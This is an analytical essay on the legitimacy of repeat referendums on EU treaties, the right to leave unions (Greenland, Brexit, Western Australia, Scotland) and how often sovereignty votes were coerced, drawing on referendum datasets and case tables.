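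Denmark won the most concessions. The Maastricht Treaty created the European Union and planned a single currency, but in Edinburgh in December 1992 the other governments agreed that Denmark could stay out of the currency, common defense, EU citizenship, and some cooperation on justice and policing. Danish politicians promised not to give up any of these opt-outs without another referendum, and they kept the promise. Danes rejected the euro in 2000 and refused to loosen the justice opt-out in 2015, and both results stood. In 2022 they voted to end the defense opt-out.

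Ireland got smaller concessions over the Nice Treaty, which prepared the EU to admit the countries that voted in 2003. The other governments declared that the treaty did not affect Irish military neutrality, but they did not change its text. The second ballot differed only in adding a constitutional ban on Ireland joining an EU common defense.

After Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty, EU leaders gave Ireland guarantees on tax, abortion and neutrality, which mostly confirmed what the treaty already meant. But they also changed the plan for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. Lisbon would have cut it to two thirds as many commissioners as there were countries, and the leaders agreed instead that each of the 27 members would keep one.

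### Why they said No, and why some changed their minds

In 1992, 43 percent of Danish No voters gave the surrender of sovereignty as their reason, and others mentioned a federal Europe or common defense. Denmark's opt-outs addressed these worries fairly directly. In Ireland in 2001, the most common reason for voting No was lack of information, at 39 percent, followed by sovereignty at 16 percent and neutrality at 12 percent. In the European Commission's survey after the 2008 vote, lack of information was again the most common reason, at 22 percent.

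Voting No to a treaty you don't understand is sensible, but it differs from the Danish No. Voters who do so want an explanation, so a second vote after a better campaign is a reasonable response. In the second Nice vote, only 14 percent of No voters cited lack of information, while 25 percent thought the treaty was a bad idea.

Between the two referendums on the Nice Treaty, the share of the Irish electorate voting No hardly changed, while the share voting Yes nearly doubled, from 16 to 31 percent. Atikcan reports political scientist Sara Hobolt's finding that 58 percent of the swing came from people who had abstained the first time and 42 percent from people who had voted No. Since the total number of No voters stayed about the same, others must have replaced those who switched. More people changed their minds over Lisbon, and a quarter of those who had voted No in 2008 voted Yes in 2009.

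Atikcan found that the Yes campaigns followed the same plan, which the Irish had learned from the Danes. They first obtained concessions, so that opponents could not repeat their old arguments, and then warned of what a second No would bring. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, Denmark's foreign minister in 1992, recalled telling voters that they would have to leave the European Community if they voted No again. In 2009, during a financial crisis, Irish campaigners used the slogan "Ruin versus Recovery".

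Both parts of the plan seem to have worked. Among Danes who had voted No, 24 percent thought the second referendum offered something new, and 40 percent of that group switched. That is about a tenth of the No voters, more than enough to reverse the 50.7 to 49.3 percent result. The share of Danes who feared exclusion from the EU rose from 14 to 21 percent. In Ireland, people who switched mostly said the treaty would help the economy or was in the country's interest. Atikcan cautions that no survey followed the same voters closely enough to prove that the campaigns caused the change, and the crisis might have moved Irish opinion anyway.

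The warnings were exaggerated, but they had some basis. The treaties gave the other members no power to expel Denmark or Ireland, and if the new treaty had failed, the old ones would have stayed in force. However, the other members could have looked for ways to go ahead without them. De Gaulle's warning to Guinea in 1958 was more coercive, because he was announcing what he would do himself.

Two of the Irish government's other decisions are harder to defend, because each removed a source of information when the main complaint of people who had voted No was that they knew too little. Before the second Nice vote, the government stopped the official Referendum Commission from setting out the arguments for and against. Between the Lisbon votes, it closed the National Forum on Europe, which had held public debates around the country.

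### The Constitution that came back as a treaty

In 2004 the member states signed a treaty establishing a Constitution for Europe. On May 29, 2005, about 55 percent of French voters rejected it, and three days later about 62 percent of Dutch voters did too. EU leaders called for a period of reflection. In June 2007 they ordered a replacement that would keep as much of the Constitution's substance as possible, and specified the exact wording of parts of the new treaty. They signed the replacement in Lisbon that December.

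The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* describes what changed between the two texts.

| Subject | Constitution, 2004 | Lisbon Treaty, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in the Council | A double majority of states and population | The same, but starting later |
| Foreign policy | A "Minister for Foreign Affairs" | Much the same job, with the title "High Representative" |
| Charter of Fundamental Rights | Part of the text | A separate document with equal legal force |
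| EU law overrides national law | Stated in the text | Left to past court rulings, with a declaration attached |

Lisbon also omitted the flag, the anthem and the word "constitution", and it amended the older treaties instead of replacing them. These changes had little effect on the EU's powers. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the former French president who had led the drafting of the Constitution, wrote in 2007 that the tools were the same and only their order in the toolbox had changed.

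The best defense of the Lisbon Treaty is that voters had rejected its predecessor partly because of its symbols. *European Union Voting and the Dutch 'Double No'*, a study of Dutch referendums in 2005 and 2016, finds that perceived threats to identity and culture mattered more than the content of the texts. People who disliked the idea of a European state might well have accepted a treaty that no longer seemed to found one. But this is a guess, and their governments could have tested it by holding another referendum.

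The French and Dutch parliaments ratified the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 without referendums. Ireland was the only one of the 27 members to hold one. The French parliament had a better justification than the Dutch, because Nicolas Sarkozy had won the 2007 presidential election after saying that he would negotiate a simpler treaty and send it to parliament. His main opponent, Ségolène Royal, had promised a referendum. As in East Germany's 1990 election, voters had chosen a government that was open about how it would proceed, though they also had many other reasons for their choice.

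### A provisional No and a final Yes

Joe Higgins, a Socialist member of the Irish parliament, asked how democratic it was to make people vote until they gave the answer the establishment wanted. His complaint is partly that the establishment gets another chance when it loses and its opponents do not. Denmark rejected Maastricht in June 1992, and France approved it that September with 51 percent of the vote. The margins were about equally thin, but only the Danes voted again, within a year of their first vote.

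A side that can call another vote after losing has an advantage, and in each of these cases only the government could call one. If every vote were a coin toss, a treaty would pass half the time with one vote and three quarters of the time if a defeat could be followed by a second vote. Real votes are not independent like coin tosses, since people remember how they voted and why.

The EU's unanimity rule makes the imbalance worse, because any one country can block a treaty before it takes effect and any one country can block its repeal afterwards. Voters who come to regret a Yes vote can elect a government that will take them out of the EU, as Britain's did, but they cannot return to the previous treaty unless every other member agrees.

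Defenders of repeat votes reply that the terms had changed, which is a good answer for Denmark, a fairly good one for Lisbon and a weak one for Nice. Opponents in 2008 had campaigned on the slogan "Ireland Can Do Better", so they had little reason to object when Ireland won concessions. The first No worked as a bargaining move, but it did much less for people who did not want the treaty on any terms.

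Turnout also rose in each repeat vote. This matters most for Nice, because barely a third of the electorate voted the first time. However, nobody would have proposed repeating that vote because of low turnout if Yes had won. Hungary's accession referendum had lower turnout than Ireland's second vote on Nice, and Hungary did not vote again.

Voters could also have refused a second time, so Ireland's two repeat votes and Denmark's one were real decisions, unlike the plebiscites of the Bonapartes. It is less clear what the voters thought they were deciding. Justesen (2007), in *The Social Choice of EU Treaties*, asks whether most Danes preferred the amended treaty to the alternatives. The 1993 result shows only that they preferred it to rejection, which many had come to believe would put Denmark outside the EU.

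Richard Corbett, a senior EU official, gave Atikcan a different argument. He asked why, if 26 countries say Yes and one says No, the 26 should suffer for it. One answer is that they had agreed to the unanimity rule. Also, the other 26 had left the decision to their parliaments in 2008, so nobody knew how their citizens would have voted.

Parliaments can still legitimately ratify treaties, and most EU countries have normally used them to do so. A country that always leaves treaties to its parliament does not favour Yes over No by its choice of procedure. The French and Dutch governments are more open to criticism because they asked their voters, lost, and then turned to parliament instead. The Dutch government could say that its referendum had only been advisory, but the main parties had promised to respect a clear result.

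Repeat votes would be easier to accept if either side could call one after losing. A country might allow a second vote after any narrow result if enough citizens signed a petition and the terms or circumstances had clearly changed. In *Voting once or voting twice*, Rose argues for a planned second referendum when the first settles only a principle and the details come later. That would suit a vote on whether to open membership talks, as in Iceland, better than a vote on a finished treaty. In Denmark, the opt-outs gave the losing side some lasting protection because governments had to ask voters before giving them up.

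### What Germany cannot transfer

Germans never voted on the Lisbon Treaty, but several members of their parliament and other citizens challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. They relied on the right to vote, arguing that electing a parliament means little if it has given away all the important decisions it used to make.

On June 30, 2009, the court ruled that Germany could ratify the treaty, but only after giving parliament a stronger role in later EU decisions. It also set limits on any future transfer of sovereignty. All eight judges agreed on the result and seven agreed on the reasoning, according to the court's press release, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009).

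- The EU may not decide on its own powers. If it could add to the list without asking, its members would have consented once to everything that followed.
- Powers must in principle be revocable, and neither the EU nor the other members may stop Germany from leaving.
- Germany must keep enough room to shape its citizens' lives. The court named criminal law, the police and the army, taxes and spending, social policy, and cultural matters such as schools and religion.
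- The German parliament must approve each deployment of German troops abroad.

The court said it would itself check whether EU institutions stayed within these limits, and could declare an EU law inapplicable in Germany if they did not. Pernice (2011) worried that this could lead Germany to hold back European integration. Another problem is that the courts of 27 countries could disagree if each decided where the EU's powers end.

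The third limit has the weakest basis. The court introduced its list as matters that people had always considered crucial to democratic self-government, which describes history more than it justifies the limit. Some federations leave schools to their member states and some self-governing countries share a currency, so it is hard to say which powers a people needs to keep. The first two limits don't depend on such a list, because they rule out transfers on any subject that can grow without further consent or that nobody can undo.

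Politicians could not remove these limits by amending the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, because it bars amendments that would abandon democracy or human dignity. The court held that only the German people could decide to enter a European federal state, because that step would be irrevocable. It said it did not need to decide whether the people could also adopt a new constitution that gave up democracy, but noted that the universal nature of dignity, freedom and equality might bind even them.

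## Leaving after consent: Greenland, Brexit and the unions that allow no exit

Germany's Constitutional Court accepted the Lisbon Treaty partly because Germany could still leave the EU. Revocability, a people's ability to take back authority it has given away, depends on a legal right to leave, the practical capacity to govern alone afterwards, and losses that people can bear.

A people may have a legal right to leave but be unable to use it, or may suffer heavily for using it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 gave every republic the right to secede freely, but Latvia could not use that right while Soviet police and troops controlled the country. Guinea used its right to independence in 1958, and France punished it severely for leaving.

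### How Greenland left

In Denmark's referendum of October 1972, about 70 percent of Greenland's voters opposed joining the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, but 63 percent of all voters were in favor. Greenland was then a Danish county, so it joined with Denmark on January 1, 1973. This transferred control of its fisheries from Copenhagen to Brussels, which, according to Maclean's, fed the desire for home rule.

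Greenlanders approved home rule by 73 percent in January 1979 and had their own parliament by May. The parliament called a vote on Community membership for February 23, 1982, and leaving won with 53 percent, by 12,615 votes to 11,180. The majority against membership had shrunk a good deal in ten years, perhaps partly because of Community grants.

The treaties had no procedure for leaving, and Greenland was not a member state, so Denmark had to propose amending the treaties and all ten members had to agree. Denmark had told the other members in 1975 that it would not oppose Greenland leaving if Greenland wished to, according to the European Commission's *Status of Greenland* (1983). The Commission wrote there that it regretted the request and complained that people did not appreciate what the Community had done for Greenland, but it recommended agreeing.

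Most of the bargaining was over fish. Fishing and fish processing made up about 40 percent of Greenland's economy, and European fleets wanted to keep working in its waters. Denmark's draft treaty did not mention fishing. The Commission proposed letting Greenland's fish into the Community freely in return for fishing quotas, and the final terms followed this plan and added an annual payment to Greenland. The member governments approved the fishing agreement through *Council Regulation (EEC) No 223/85* on January 29, 1985, and Greenland left three days later.

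Greenland had no legal right to leave the European Community, but it was able to because nobody with a veto used it. It had something the other members wanted, and it could rely on Denmark for money, defense and diplomacy, a reliance that would make leaving Denmark much harder.

### Greenland's next exit

Greenland's Self-Government Act of 2009 recognizes the Greenlandic people's right to choose independence. Section 21 requires the Danish and Greenlandic governments to negotiate terms, which Greenland's parliament and voters must approve. Denmark's parliament must also consent, so the right is not quite unilateral. Greenland has about 56,000 people, and a Danish grant provides roughly half of its government's revenue.

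In 2025 and 2026 US President Donald Trump repeatedly demanded Greenland. He threatened European allies with tariffs that would last until the United States controlled the island (Sutherland 2026, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*), and for a time he refused to rule out military force. In a January 2025 poll, 85 percent of Greenlanders opposed joining the United States.

The three governments signed a defense agreement on September 22, 2026. It allows new American bases but leaves sovereignty with Denmark. It has no end date, and the parties can amend it only by mutual agreement (Percival, 2026, *Trump secures Greenland military deal*). If Greenland becomes independent, it is to stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations under the deal. NATO's treaty lets any member leave on a year's notice, but an independent Greenland would already have promised not to use that right.

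Trump said the deal gave Washington permanent control over Greenland's security, while Denmark and Greenland said it would not compromise sovereignty (Reuters, *Greenland, Denmark say Trump deal won't compromise sovereignty*, 2026). Both claims are partly right. Greenland keeps its path to independence, and the *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs) recognizes the Greenlandic people's right to self-determination and cites the procedure in section 21. But the preamble also says the parties want to reinforce the "permanent nature" of their defense arrangements.

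The researcher Sara Olsvig sees value in the reference to section 21, because it makes the United States acknowledge a right that had been a matter between Greenland and Denmark (Petersen (2026), in *Derfor er Grønlands selvbestemmelse med i forsvarsaftalen med USA*). The Associated Press' *Trump's push to acquire Greenland almost broke NATO* (2026) suggests that Greenland may be the winner, since it now helps shape its own foreign policy.

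Greenland's parliament approved the security deal with the US on November 3 by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Denmark's parliament approved it on November 19 by 109 to none, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026). The absence of opposing votes is weak evidence that lawmakers liked the terms, because rejecting the deal might have led Trump to renew his threats.

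### How Article 50 works

Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, EU members have had the legal right that Greenland lacked. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union sets out the steps:

1. A member decides to leave under its own constitution. It needs no reason and no permission.
2. It notifies the other governments, which starts a two-year clock.
3. The two sides negotiate the terms of departure. A large majority of the remaining governments must approve them, along with the European Parliament.
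4. Membership ends when the agreement takes effect, or after two years if there is none. Extending the deadline takes unanimity.
5. A former member that wants to return must apply like any other country.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2018 that a country can unilaterally cancel its notice of withdrawal at any time before it leaves.

The deadline protects a departing country from endless delay but weakens that country's position in the talks. Britain depended far more on trade with the EU than the EU did on trade with Britain, so the British government was more alarmed than the EU by the prospect of Britain leaving without an agreement.

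### What did Leave authorize?

On June 23, 2016, the United Kingdom voted to leave the EU by 17.4 million votes to 16.1 million, with 51.9 percent in favor. Scotland and Northern Ireland voted to remain but had to leave with the rest of the country, much as Greenland had to enter the European Community with Denmark.

The ballot offered a choice between remaining in the EU and leaving it. It did not specify whether, after leaving, Britain would keep access to the single market as Norway has, form a customs union with the EU, or do neither. The referendum was legally advisory, although the government had promised to carry out the voters' decision.

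The first legal dispute was over who could act on the result. Prime Minister Theresa May claimed that ministers could give notice under Article 50 without Parliament's approval. In January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled against her by eight to three, because leaving would remove rights that Parliament had put into British law. Parliament then authorized the notice by a large majority, though most members had supported Remain.

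Agreeing on terms was much harder. The House of Commons rejected May's withdrawal agreement three times in early 2019, the first time by 432 to 202. Members also voted on alternatives, including a customs union and another referendum, but none won a majority. The customs union came closest, losing by three votes in the second round. There may have been no majority for any particular way of leaving, even though most voters had chosen to leave.

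Supporters of another referendum argued that people had approved the principle of leaving and should now vote on the terms. Opponents replied that Leave had won under the announced rules and should not have to win twice. Their complaint was fair, but only because the government had not announced in 2015 the kind of planned second vote that Rose recommends.

May's successor, Boris Johnson, suspended Parliament for five weeks that September, shortly before a deadline for leaving. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the suspension unlawful, and Parliament met again the next day. Johnson negotiated a revised agreement and won an 80-seat majority in December with 44 percent of the vote. Parties that wanted another referendum or no Brexit won about half. The election gave Johnson the authority to pass his agreement, but it doesn't show that most voters preferred the agreement to staying in the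 EU. Britain left on January 31, 2020, and stopped following most EU rules at the end of that year.

### The cost, and second thoughts

The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, has long assumed that Brexit will leave productivity about 4 percent lower in the long run than if Britain had stayed in the EU. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it had already reduced output by 6 to 8 percent. Even the lower estimate is a large permanent loss. Both estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe how Britain would have done inside the EU, and because the pandemic and the energy crisis make it harder to isolate the effect of leaving.

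Barber (2026), in *Majority of Brits would vote to rejoin the EU in referendum re-run*, reports a YouGov poll from the autumn of 2026 in which 52 percent of Britons would vote to rejoin and 27 percent to stay out. Support was lower in the spring of 2021, when only 47 percent of those with an opinion wanted to rejoin, according to YouGov polls listed in the *Polling tracker* of the campaign group Stay European. But YouGov's *Public opinion on a rejoin referendum* finds the public split on whether rejoining should be a priority.

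Persuasion's *How solid is opinion shift on Brexit and Rejoin?* (2026) estimates that deaths and new voters account for about 40 percent of the fall in support for Leave in England and Wales, and that people changing their minds account for the rest. Kellner (2026), in *The Brexit majority has gone for ever*, points out that most of the 2016 referendum voters who are still alive backed Remain.

If living people want a different answer, that is a better reason to repeat the 2016 Brexit referendum than the deaths of people who voted in it. Britain had also held a referendum in 1975, when 67 percent chose to stay in the Community, and voters' deaths would have weakened that result long before 2016. If a vote expires when enough of its voters die, every settlement needs renewing, including the ones we like.

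They could get one, but could not simply undo the first. Every EU member would have to agree to Britain's return, and Britain might not recover its old budget rebate or its exemption from the euro. YouGov's *If the government decides to rejoin EU* finds that people across all voting groups would want another referendum before Britain rejoined.

### Why Britain was able to leave

Britain had kept a working state throughout its 47 years of membership, with its own army, police, tax system, currency and civil service. Its courts could rule against the government, and the government obeyed them. Parliament also copied most existing EU law into British law, so that rules on matters such as food safety stayed in force after Britain left.

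By the time Britain left the EU, it had lost some of its capacity to govern alone. It had to recruit trade negotiators, because the EU had negotiated for it since the 1970s, and build new customs systems. Britain also could not leave completely, and Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods to avoid a hard border with Ireland.

A right to leave becomes less useful if people lose the skills and institutions they would need afterwards. Leaving the EU could become almost impossible this way, even with Article 50 still in force. A country that had adopted the euro would also have to create a currency, probably while savers were moving their money abroad.

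### Unions that refused

Western Australia joined the Australian federation after almost 70 percent of its voters approved in 1900. On April 8, 1933, about 66 percent voted to leave. Farmers and miners complained that federal tariffs raised their costs while protecting factories in the east, and the Depression made this worse. But on the same day voters elected a Labor government that opposed secession, so it is unclear how much they wanted to leave and how much they wanted better terms.

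The new government still sent a delegation to London with a petition, because the British Parliament had created the federation by statute and could in theory amend it. In 1935 a committee of both Houses advised against even receiving the petition. By convention, Britain legislated on such matters only at the request of the Australian federal government, which opposed secession. Western Australia had its own parliament, courts and police, so it had much of what it needed to govern itself, but it had no legal way to leave. Extra federal grants and an economic recovery helped end the campaign.

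The United States Supreme Court considered secession in *Texas v. White* (1869), a case about government bonds. Texas's Confederate government had sold the bonds during the Civil War, and its postwar government sued to recover them. Only a state could bring the case directly to the Court, so the judges had to decide whether Texas had ever stopped being one.

The Supreme Court ruled by five to three that Texas had not left the Union. Chief Justice Salmon Chase reasoned that the Articles of Confederation had called the Union perpetual and that the Constitution was meant to make it "more perfect", so a state could leave only "through revolution, or through consent of the States". The argument is thin, since the Constitution does not mention leaving and Texas joined decades after the Articles had lapsed. The Civil War had already settled the matter by the time the Court ruled.

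Texas's claim to have chosen secession was also weak. Its voters approved it in 1861 by about three to one, but almost a third of Texans were enslaved and could not vote. Their consent mattered most, because Texas seceded mainly to protect slavery.

A union can permit an exit that its founding treaty does not provide for, as Britain did with Scotland. In 2012 the British and Scottish governments agreed on a referendum, and the British Parliament temporarily gave Scotland's parliament the power to hold it. Scots voted against independence by 55 to 45 percent on September 18, 2014, with a turnout of 85 percent. Both governments had promised to respect the result, so voters had a real choice about whether to stay.

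The British government gave Scotland's parliament the power to hold only one independence referendum. It has since refused several requests for another, and in 2022 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Scotland's parliament could not call one on its own. Canada's Supreme Court was more generous to Quebec in 1998. It held that a province could not leave unilaterally, but that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate.

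### How long should consent last?

| Type of consent | What happens if people do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless renewed | The authority ends | A government with a fixed term |
| Can be withdrawn | The authority continues | EU membership |
| Given once for all | The authority continues, and the people cannot end it alone | Statehood in the US |

When consent expires, those who hold power must ask for it again. This is valuable when people cannot know in advance what they are agreeing to, or when the arrangement will outlive most of those who approved it. If Newfoundland's Commission had been given ten years, as William Coaker wanted, nobody would have needed to argue over whether the country was self-supporting. Similarly, Northern Ireland's Assembly must vote periodically on whether to keep the EU's rules on goods, and in December 2024 it voted to keep them by 48 to 36.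 The drawback is uncertainty, because a business may not build a factory if the rules could change in four years. An expiry date also achieves little if nobody else is ready to govern when it arrives.

If consent lasts until it is withdrawn, an arrangement that works can continue without a campaign every few years, which allows longer plans. But those who are unhappy with it have to organize, win a vote and find a government willing to act, and the authority they want to leave may have grown stronger in the meantime.

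There are reasonable arguments for making consent permanent. Abraham Lincoln argued in 1861 that if a minority could leave whenever it lost, a minority of that minority could later do the same, until no government was left. Members of a union also take on shared debts and defend one another, which is risky if a partner can leave once it has benefited. And a region that leaves may take with it people who need the union's protection, such as enslaved Texans.

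These arguments are strongest when the people who cannot leave still have a vote, as Western Australians and Texans do. Hobbes's subjects could neither leave nor vote, and making consent permanent takes away the last peaceful remedy from people in that position.

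## How often votes on sovereignty were coerced or contested

Nobody knows what share of votes on sovereignty involved coercion. The main datasets record who called each vote and how it came out, but not whether people were free to vote No. They allow a partial count of contested votes, meaning votes that one side thought should not take place.

### What the largest dataset counts

Mendez and Germann list 602 sovereignty referendums from 499 separate events. They count each territory that votes, so the joint vote of Egypt and Syria in 1958 counts twice. For each vote they record the question, the turnout, the Yes share and the political setting. They sort the votes by direction and by whether full, partial or pooled sovereignty is at stake, which gives 12 types, such as unification, independence and joining a supranational body. Ballots with several options form a separate group.

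They also place 523 of the votes in eight historical clusters. The totals below come from adding up their published figures.

| Cluster | Votes | Toward a new center | Away from a center | Several options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation of the United States | 107 | 74 | 26 | 7 |
| French Revolution | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Switzerland and Italy, 1848–1870 | 43 | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| After the First World War | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
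| Decolonization | 123 | 38 | 67 | 18 |
| After communism | 71 | 7 | 64 | 0 |
| EU and NATO | 49 | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Devolution and separatism | 99 | 0 | 98 | 1 |
| Total | 523 | 233 | 264 | 26 |

About 45 percent of these votes, 233 in all, moved authority toward a new center, but far fewer ended a people's self-government. In 66 of them, American territories voted on becoming states, which usually gave their residents more say. Another 46 were about joining the EU or NATO or giving them more powers. In 55 "transfers", a territory was to pass from one state to another, and many of those territories had never governed themselves. Votes to give up an independent state are mostly among the 51 "unifications", 33 of which took place in Switzerland and Italy.

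Until 1945, sovereignty referendums were held mostly in North America and Europe, and most transferred authority to a new central authority. They then spread to the rest of the world, and votes on independence and autonomy became more common. The collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia led to 34 such votes in 1991 alone.

Most of the 602 proposals passed, usually by a wide margin, though Mendez and Germann chart the pass rates without giving an overall figure. Proposals to leave a supranational body were the exception. Voters rejected two of the three, in Britain's 1975 vote on the European Community and Spain's 1986 vote on NATO, and both governments had wanted that result. Mendez and Germann warn that many votes were far from free and that organizers probably rigged quite a few, but they did not code votes for either. Their published data stop in 2012, though they offer a provisional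 version up to 2017.

### Contested votes and coerced votes

The best count of contested votes covers only those on whether a region should gain autonomy or secede. Germann (2022), in *Pax Populi?*, classified 106 such votes from 1946 to 2012. He called a vote agreed if leaders of both the state and the minority publicly supported the vote and its terms, and unilateral otherwise. He classified 45 as agreed and 61, or 58 percent, as unilateral.

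He found that a new separatist war was about 11 percentage points more likely in the year of a unilateral vote and the year after, and about 2 points less likely following an agreed one. His model controls for many other causes of war, but governments and separatists agree on a vote more easily where war is already unlikely, so he doesn't claim to have fully isolated the effect.

The 58 percent is a poor estimate of the share of votes that were coerced, because whether a vote was contested does not show whether it was coerced. Germann's case notes class the Baltic independence votes of 1991 as unilateral because Moscow called them illegal, but the troops there favored a No vote. The notes class Turkmenistan's independence vote that October as agreed because Moscow no longer objected, although Turkmenistan was a one-party dictatorship.

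Sanjaume-Calvet (2021), in *Plebiscitarianism Revisited*, asks what organizers wanted from 93 independence referendums held since 1945. He codes whether the parties agreed to the vote and whether the new authorities already controlled the territory, which gives four strategic uses:

- Leverage. A movement without control of the territory holds a vote to force the state to negotiate, as in Catalonia in 2017.
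- Signalling. Authorities already in control seek recognition, as in Somaliland in 2001.
- Decision. Both sides agree to let the voters settle the matter, as in Scotland in 2014.
- Ratification. A vote confirms a settlement that the parties have already reached, as in South Sudan in 2011.

He counts 38 decision votes, but 35 took place in overseas territories, where independence often had no chance of winning. The other three were in Nevis in 1998, Montenegro in 2006 and Scotland. None of the 37 leverage votes produced an internationally recognized state. His coding comes closest to measuring force because it records who controlled the territory, but soldiers can control a territory without threatening its voters.

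The Referendum Database in Aarau, Switzerland, is much larger, with more than 3,000 national and 15,000 subnational votes on every subject since 1791. *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database holds about 80 pieces of information on each vote, including what triggered it, the question, the turnout and the outcome. The paper counts 30 national votes in 2025, none of which transferred sovereignty. The closest to doing so were in Ecuador, where 60 percent voted against letting foreign military bases return, and in Hungary, where the government held an unofficial poll on Ukraine joining the EU. The Hungarian government announced that 95 percent were against, a figure nobody could verify.

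In a smaller dataset, CONREF, Rodon, Guinjoan and Ioannidis (2025) follow political parties before and after 77 sovereignty referendums. None of these projects lists coercion among its variables.

### Fifteen cases against the seven tests

Without such data, the alternative is to judge cases one at a time. The table does this for 15 transfers of sovereignty or self-government.

| Case | Entitled body | Free from force | Alternatives | Information | Procedure | Power to refuse | Way back |
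|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1707 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Pass | Partial | Partial | Fail |
| France, 1851 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partial | Fail | Fail |
| Southern Italy, 1860 | Pass | Partial | Fail | Partial | Partial | Fail | Fail |
| Fiji, 1874 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Fail |
| Schleswig, 1920 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
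| Newfoundland, 1933 | Partial | Pass | Fail | Partial | Pass | Partial | Partial |
| Saar, 1935 | Pass | Partial | Partial | Partial | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Austria, 1938 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Latvia, 1940 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Newfoundland, 1948 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partial | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| West New Guinea, 1969 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
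| Cocos Islands, 1984 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| East Germany, 1990 | Pass | Pass | Partial | Partial | Pass | Partial | Fail |
| Denmark on Maastricht, 1993 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partial | Pass | Pass | Partial |
| Crimea, 2014 | Partial | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Many of these marks are debatable. A men-only electorate passes if that was normal at the time, but Austria fails because the Nazis barred so many voters. East Germany passes on entitlement despite a weaker mandate for the route it took. Crimea gets a partial mark on entitlement because its right to decide alone is open to dispute. A refusal that was possible but ruinous also earns a partial mark, as in Fiji and in Newfoundland in 1933. West New Guinea fails on alternatives because the option to leave existed formally but not in practice.

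The last column is the strictest. Newfoundland gets a partial mark there because the promise of restoration had no date, and Denmark gets one because in 1993 a member could leave only by negotiation. Readers who accept permanent unions could ignore this column. Schleswig and the Cocos Islands would then pass everything, though neither was a large self-governing people giving up its independence.

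### What to divide by

A third of the cases in the table fail on freedom from force, but they were chosen to be instructive, so that share is not an estimate for history as a whole. Even with a complete count of coerced votes, the rate would depend on which votes were included. Suppose that 60 of all 602 votes were coerced, including 30 of the 55 on transfer to another state and 3 of the 300 held in democracies. These numbers are invented, except for the totals of 602 and 55. The rate of coercion would be about 10% for all votes, 55% for transfers to another state and 1% for votes in democracies.

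| Share of | Coerced | Total | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 60 | 602 | 10% |
| Transfers to another state | 30 | 55 | 55% |
| Votes in democracies | 3 | 300 | 1% |

The 10 percent figure is low because it includes American territories voting on statehood and regions voting on autonomy, where few organizers had reason to use force. The 1 percent figure is low almost by definition, since a government that regularly coerces voters isn't a democracy. The figure for transfers is the most relevant to whether people freely give authority away.

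The true share of transfer votes that were coerced or contested could easily be high. Of the 55 transfer votes, 11 belong to revolutionary France and 7 to the unification of Italy. In these votes, about a third of the total, the forces on the ground usually wanted a Yes. That doesn't prove each vote was coerced, but it gives much more reason to suspect coercion than the dataset as a whole does.

Germann's figures for contested votes depend on which votes are counted. Of the votes he classified, 58 percent were unilateral, but the share was 77 percent (36 of 47) among those on outright secession. If the 156 votes he left unclassified had all been held by agreement, the unilateral share of all votes would be 23 percent.

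### When 99 percent is believable

A nearly unanimous result is a reasonable warning sign, because people rarely agree so completely about anything important. Mendez and Germann found the most lopsided results in the 20 or so votes on whether a region should leave one state for another. The typical Yes share was close to 100 percent, and separatists had organized many of these votes on their own.

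But on August 13, 1905, Norwegians voted to end their union with Sweden by 368,208 to 184. That majority, 99.95 percent, was larger than the one the Nazis announced in Austria. Norway already had its own parliament and government, and shared a king and a foreign policy with Sweden. Its parliament had declared the union over in June, and Sweden wanted evidence that the people agreed. About 85 percent of eligible men voted. Women could not vote, but more than 240,000 signed a petition in support.

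The best reason to believe the August result is that 21 percent of voters said No three months later, when the government asked them to approve a Danish prince as king. The prince still won, but Norwegians were evidently able to vote against their government when they disagreed with it. The August vote also differed from a transfer of power to a new ruler because Norwegians were gaining authority rather than giving it up.

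In March 2013, Falkland Islanders voted 1,513 to 3 to remain a British territory. Argentina, which claims the islands, contested the vote, but there is little sign that anyone was coerced.

A boycott can also produce a nearly unanimous result. In Northern Ireland's 1973 vote on whether to stay in the United Kingdom or join Ireland, about 99 percent chose the United Kingdom because Catholic parties had told their supporters to stay home. New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, rejected independence by 57 percent in 2018 and 53 percent in 2020. Independence supporters boycotted a third vote in 2021, so turnout fell from 86 to 44 percent and the No share rose to 96.5 percent, though opinion had shifted far less.

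A modest majority doesn't prove that a vote was honest, since officials who invent a result can invent 70 percent as easily as 99. Turnout, earlier results and the opposition's freedom to campaign are therefore more informative than the percentage alone.

### Votes that never took place

Every dataset of referendums leaves out people who were never given a vote. The UN promised Western Sahara a vote on independence in 1991 and has never held it. Mendez and Germann's definition also excludes decisions by chiefs, parliaments and selected assemblies, so it omits Latvia in 1940 and West New Guinea in 1969, two of the worst cases in the table above.

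Organizers also tend to call votes they expect to win, and Mendez and Germann found that results usually matched the organizers' wishes. In March 1991, less than a year before the Soviet Union broke up, its leader Mikhail Gorbachev comfortably won a referendum on preserving it. The vote covered the whole country, but the republics most eager to leave, including the Baltic states and Georgia, refused to take part. He would very likely have lost separate votes in those republics.

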